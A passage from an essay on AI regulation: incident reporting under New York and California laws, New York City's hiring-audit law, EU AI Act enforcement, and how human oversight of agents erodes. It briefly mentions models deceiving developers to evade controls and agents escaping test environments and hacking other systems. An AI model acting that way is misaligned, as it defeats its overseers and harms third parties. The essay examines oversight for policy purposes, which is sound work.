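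American state laws also set reporting deadlines, but for a much smaller group of companies. From January 2027, New York will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Both laws also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which makes it easier for outsiders to see whether a developer has loosened its own rules.

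The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A loss of control can therefore trigger a report before anyone is hurt, which is rare among reporting duties.

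None of these laws applies to the finance team, because the company isn't a frontier developer and the £18,032 it might lose to a fraudster is far below any of the thresholds. A manager can approve 400 invoices a day without reading them and break none of these laws. The company benefits only if the developer of its agent publishes something that leads the risk officer to test again.

In the EU, the nearest equivalent is the duty on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that these developers must report serious incidents under a separate article. According to the Commission's answers, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls in this group, so these duties could extend to more models as agents improve.

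### What happened when New York City required audits

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. No such audit has taken place yet, so the best evidence on what requiring audits achieves comes from a city law about hiring.

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers there may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They also have to publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

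impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under discrimination law. The audit covers the tool's output but does not test whether recruiters notice when it is wrong.

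In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without these documents did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others could decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Employers could opt out because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters consider the score along with everything else therefore needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to publish that decision.

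A company with a human overseer is thus exempt from the check that might show whether the overseer is doing anything. Authority drift makes this worse. Recruiters may weigh the score sensibly in the first month but follow it almost automatically by the twelfth. The employer should have had an audit by then, but nobody is required to look again at how recruiters use the score.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. The city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The state's auditors may have applied a stricter standard, but a gap that large suggests the department was missing most of the non-compliance it was supposed to find.

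The EU's approach closes part of this loophole. A developer can claim that a system for a listed use isn't high-risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the developer has to document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so an agent that ranks applicants would normally still count as high-risk.

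EU law is weaker on outside checks. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve external assessors before sale, so the hiring agent's developer will assess its own compliance. No article requires an independent test of the Dublin overseers after the sale, but an audit meant to detect erosion would have to include one. The auditor could run a seeded-error test by giving the overseers applications with known faults in the agent's ranking. The auditor would not need access to the model and could repeat the test when a new model replaces it.

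### Can regulators detect erosion themselves?

Regulators that can inspect AI models themselves don't have to wait for reports. The European Commission gained this power over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

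The July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model. The AI Office can order access to a system and explanations of how it works, inspect premises, copy records and appoint outside experts. It can use many of these powers on its own initiative, before it opens a formal investigation. If a company offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and reopen the case after a material change in the facts. For example, a developer might commit to quarterly seeded-error tests, and a new model could be a reason to reopen the case.

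On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

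If the investigations go ahead, they will show that the Commission is willing to act against large developers, but they will be poor evidence that it can detect erosion. An agent that hacks another organisation is a visible failure, and the Commission learned of these events because the companies disclosed them. A company whose monitoring had weakened enough to miss an escape would have had nothing to disclose.

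The Commission could look for earlier signs by repeating the tests in which AISI measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and comparing each new model with the last. Its power to evaluate models seems to allow this, and the results wouldn't depend on what developers chose to report. It would need enough skilled people, and the amending law calls for more permanent staff with technical expertise. But these tests cover only the model, so they can't detect changes in how people use it, such as recruiters in Dublin no longer reading applications.

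That would fall to national authorities, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had notified the Commission of their official contact point for the Act. Three more were waiting for a final national decision. The Dublin office is therefore in one of the better-prepared countries, but its regulator won't have a duty of oversight to enforce until December 2027.

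### How law can keep pace

A law that describes today's technology goes out of date, but one that avoids all detail is hard to enforce. Legislators have several ways to handle this tradeoff.

An outcome-based duty specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. For example, a duty to show that overseers catch at least 70% of planted errors applies equally to a scoring tool and to an agent that interviews candidates. The AI Act already provides a basis for such a duty. Under Article 72, developers must check that a system continues to meet the Act's requirements throughout its lifetime, and one of those requirements is that people can oversee it effectively. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the template included results from planted-error tests, developers would have a reason to collect them from deployers, and regulators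 could track how the results change over time. However, the template will be voluntary, and a fixed pass mark would give companies a reason to plant easy errors unless an outsider chose them.

Technical standards can fill in the details of a statute and are easier to revise. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. However, this makes regulation depend on the people who write the standards. Their delays were one of the main reasons the EU postponed its high-risk rules for listed uses by 16 months.

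A review clause requires the Commission to reassess the list of high-risk uses every year, and the Commission can amend the list without the full legislative procedure. It published its first review in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change the list. It also identified a gap concerning AI that generates sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The Commission was probably confirming a known gap, because Parliament and the member states had reached political agreement on an amending law to ban such systems two weeks before the review came out. The ban took effect on 2 December.

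A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. This can be dangerous for safety rules, because a deadlocked parliament would end the protection by doing nothing. Letting exemptions expire makes more sense. For example, a regulator could allow a hospital to use an agent with less human review for two years. Full review would then return unless the hospital produced new test results.

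Regulatory sandboxes, as EU law calls them, let companies try a system under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Every member state must have access to at least one by August 2027, and the AI Office can set one up at EU level. A regulator could use a sandbox trial to learn how many of an agent's errors recruiters catch at 50 applications a day and at 200. But because the recruiters would know they were being tested, the trial would probably overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work, and the regulator would learn little about how vigilant they are two years later.

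### Are adaptable rules easier to weaken?

Companies that dislike a rule can lobby to change it at every review, and they have more money and patience for this than the people the rule protects. The 2026 amendment lends this objection some support. It entered into force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it delayed the high-risk rules, weakened the AI literacy duty and dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template.

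But the EU made these changes through its ordinary legislative procedure, not a special mechanism for adapting the rules. The statute fixed the original dates, and legislators moved them once it became clear that nobody was ready. A rigid rule that companies can't follow may be more likely to fail than one that officials can adjust. The better reply to the objection is therefore to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, a regulator might be free to add a test after a serious incident but need published evidence and an outside review to remove one.

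The amendment contains a modest version of this. The Commission can exempt products already covered by other EU laws from parts of the AI Act, but only if those laws protect people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Parliament or the member states can also block the change within three months. Such conditions help prevent officials from quietly weakening the rules, but the legislature can still repeal both the conditions and the rules.

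The dispute over when the high-risk rules should start shows that some kinds of flexibility can encourage delay. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) defended a plan to start the rules once standards and other support were available, with a final date as a backstop. This would have tied the start of the rules to companies' ability to comply, but it would also have given anyone who wanted a delay a reason to hold up the standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That seems the better choice for a safety duty, because companies can plan for a fixed date and nobody can postpone the rules by holding up the standards.

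### How the four kinds of duty hold up

| Duty | What does it rely on? | Does that weaken as the AI improves? | Would anyone notice? | What happens when it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To provide for oversight | Overseers who can use the controls they have | Yes, as the work becomes harder to follow | Only if someone tests the overseers | Errors get through a process that looks compliant |
| To monitor after deployment | Developers who get honest data from deployers, about people as well as the AI | Partly: more of the agent's work becomes hard to measure | Yes, if the data include a regular test of oversight | Good average performance hides weaker checking |
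| To report incidents | Someone who notices the harm and connects it to the AI | Yes, as errors become rarer and more convincing | Probably not, because a lack of reports looks like safety | The authority learns too late or not at all |
| To submit to audit | An independent auditor who measures the right thing, and a company that can't opt out | Little for tests of people, more for claims about the model | If a second auditor repeats some of the work | A clean report stays in use after it stops being true |

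An annual audit is infrequent for a system that changes monthly. If something goes wrong at a random point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average. Monitoring can detect problems between audits, and an auditor can check whether the monitoring data are reported honestly, so the two duties are more useful together than alone. Incident reports are still necessary for failures that neither was designed to catch.

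The finance team's invoice agent falls outside nearly all of these duties, and will remain outside them after 2027 unless legislators extend the list of high-risk uses. Older law may cover it better, because auditors of company accounts already examine controls over payments. They could ask what share of planted false invoices the manager catches, just as they ask who can sign a cheque.
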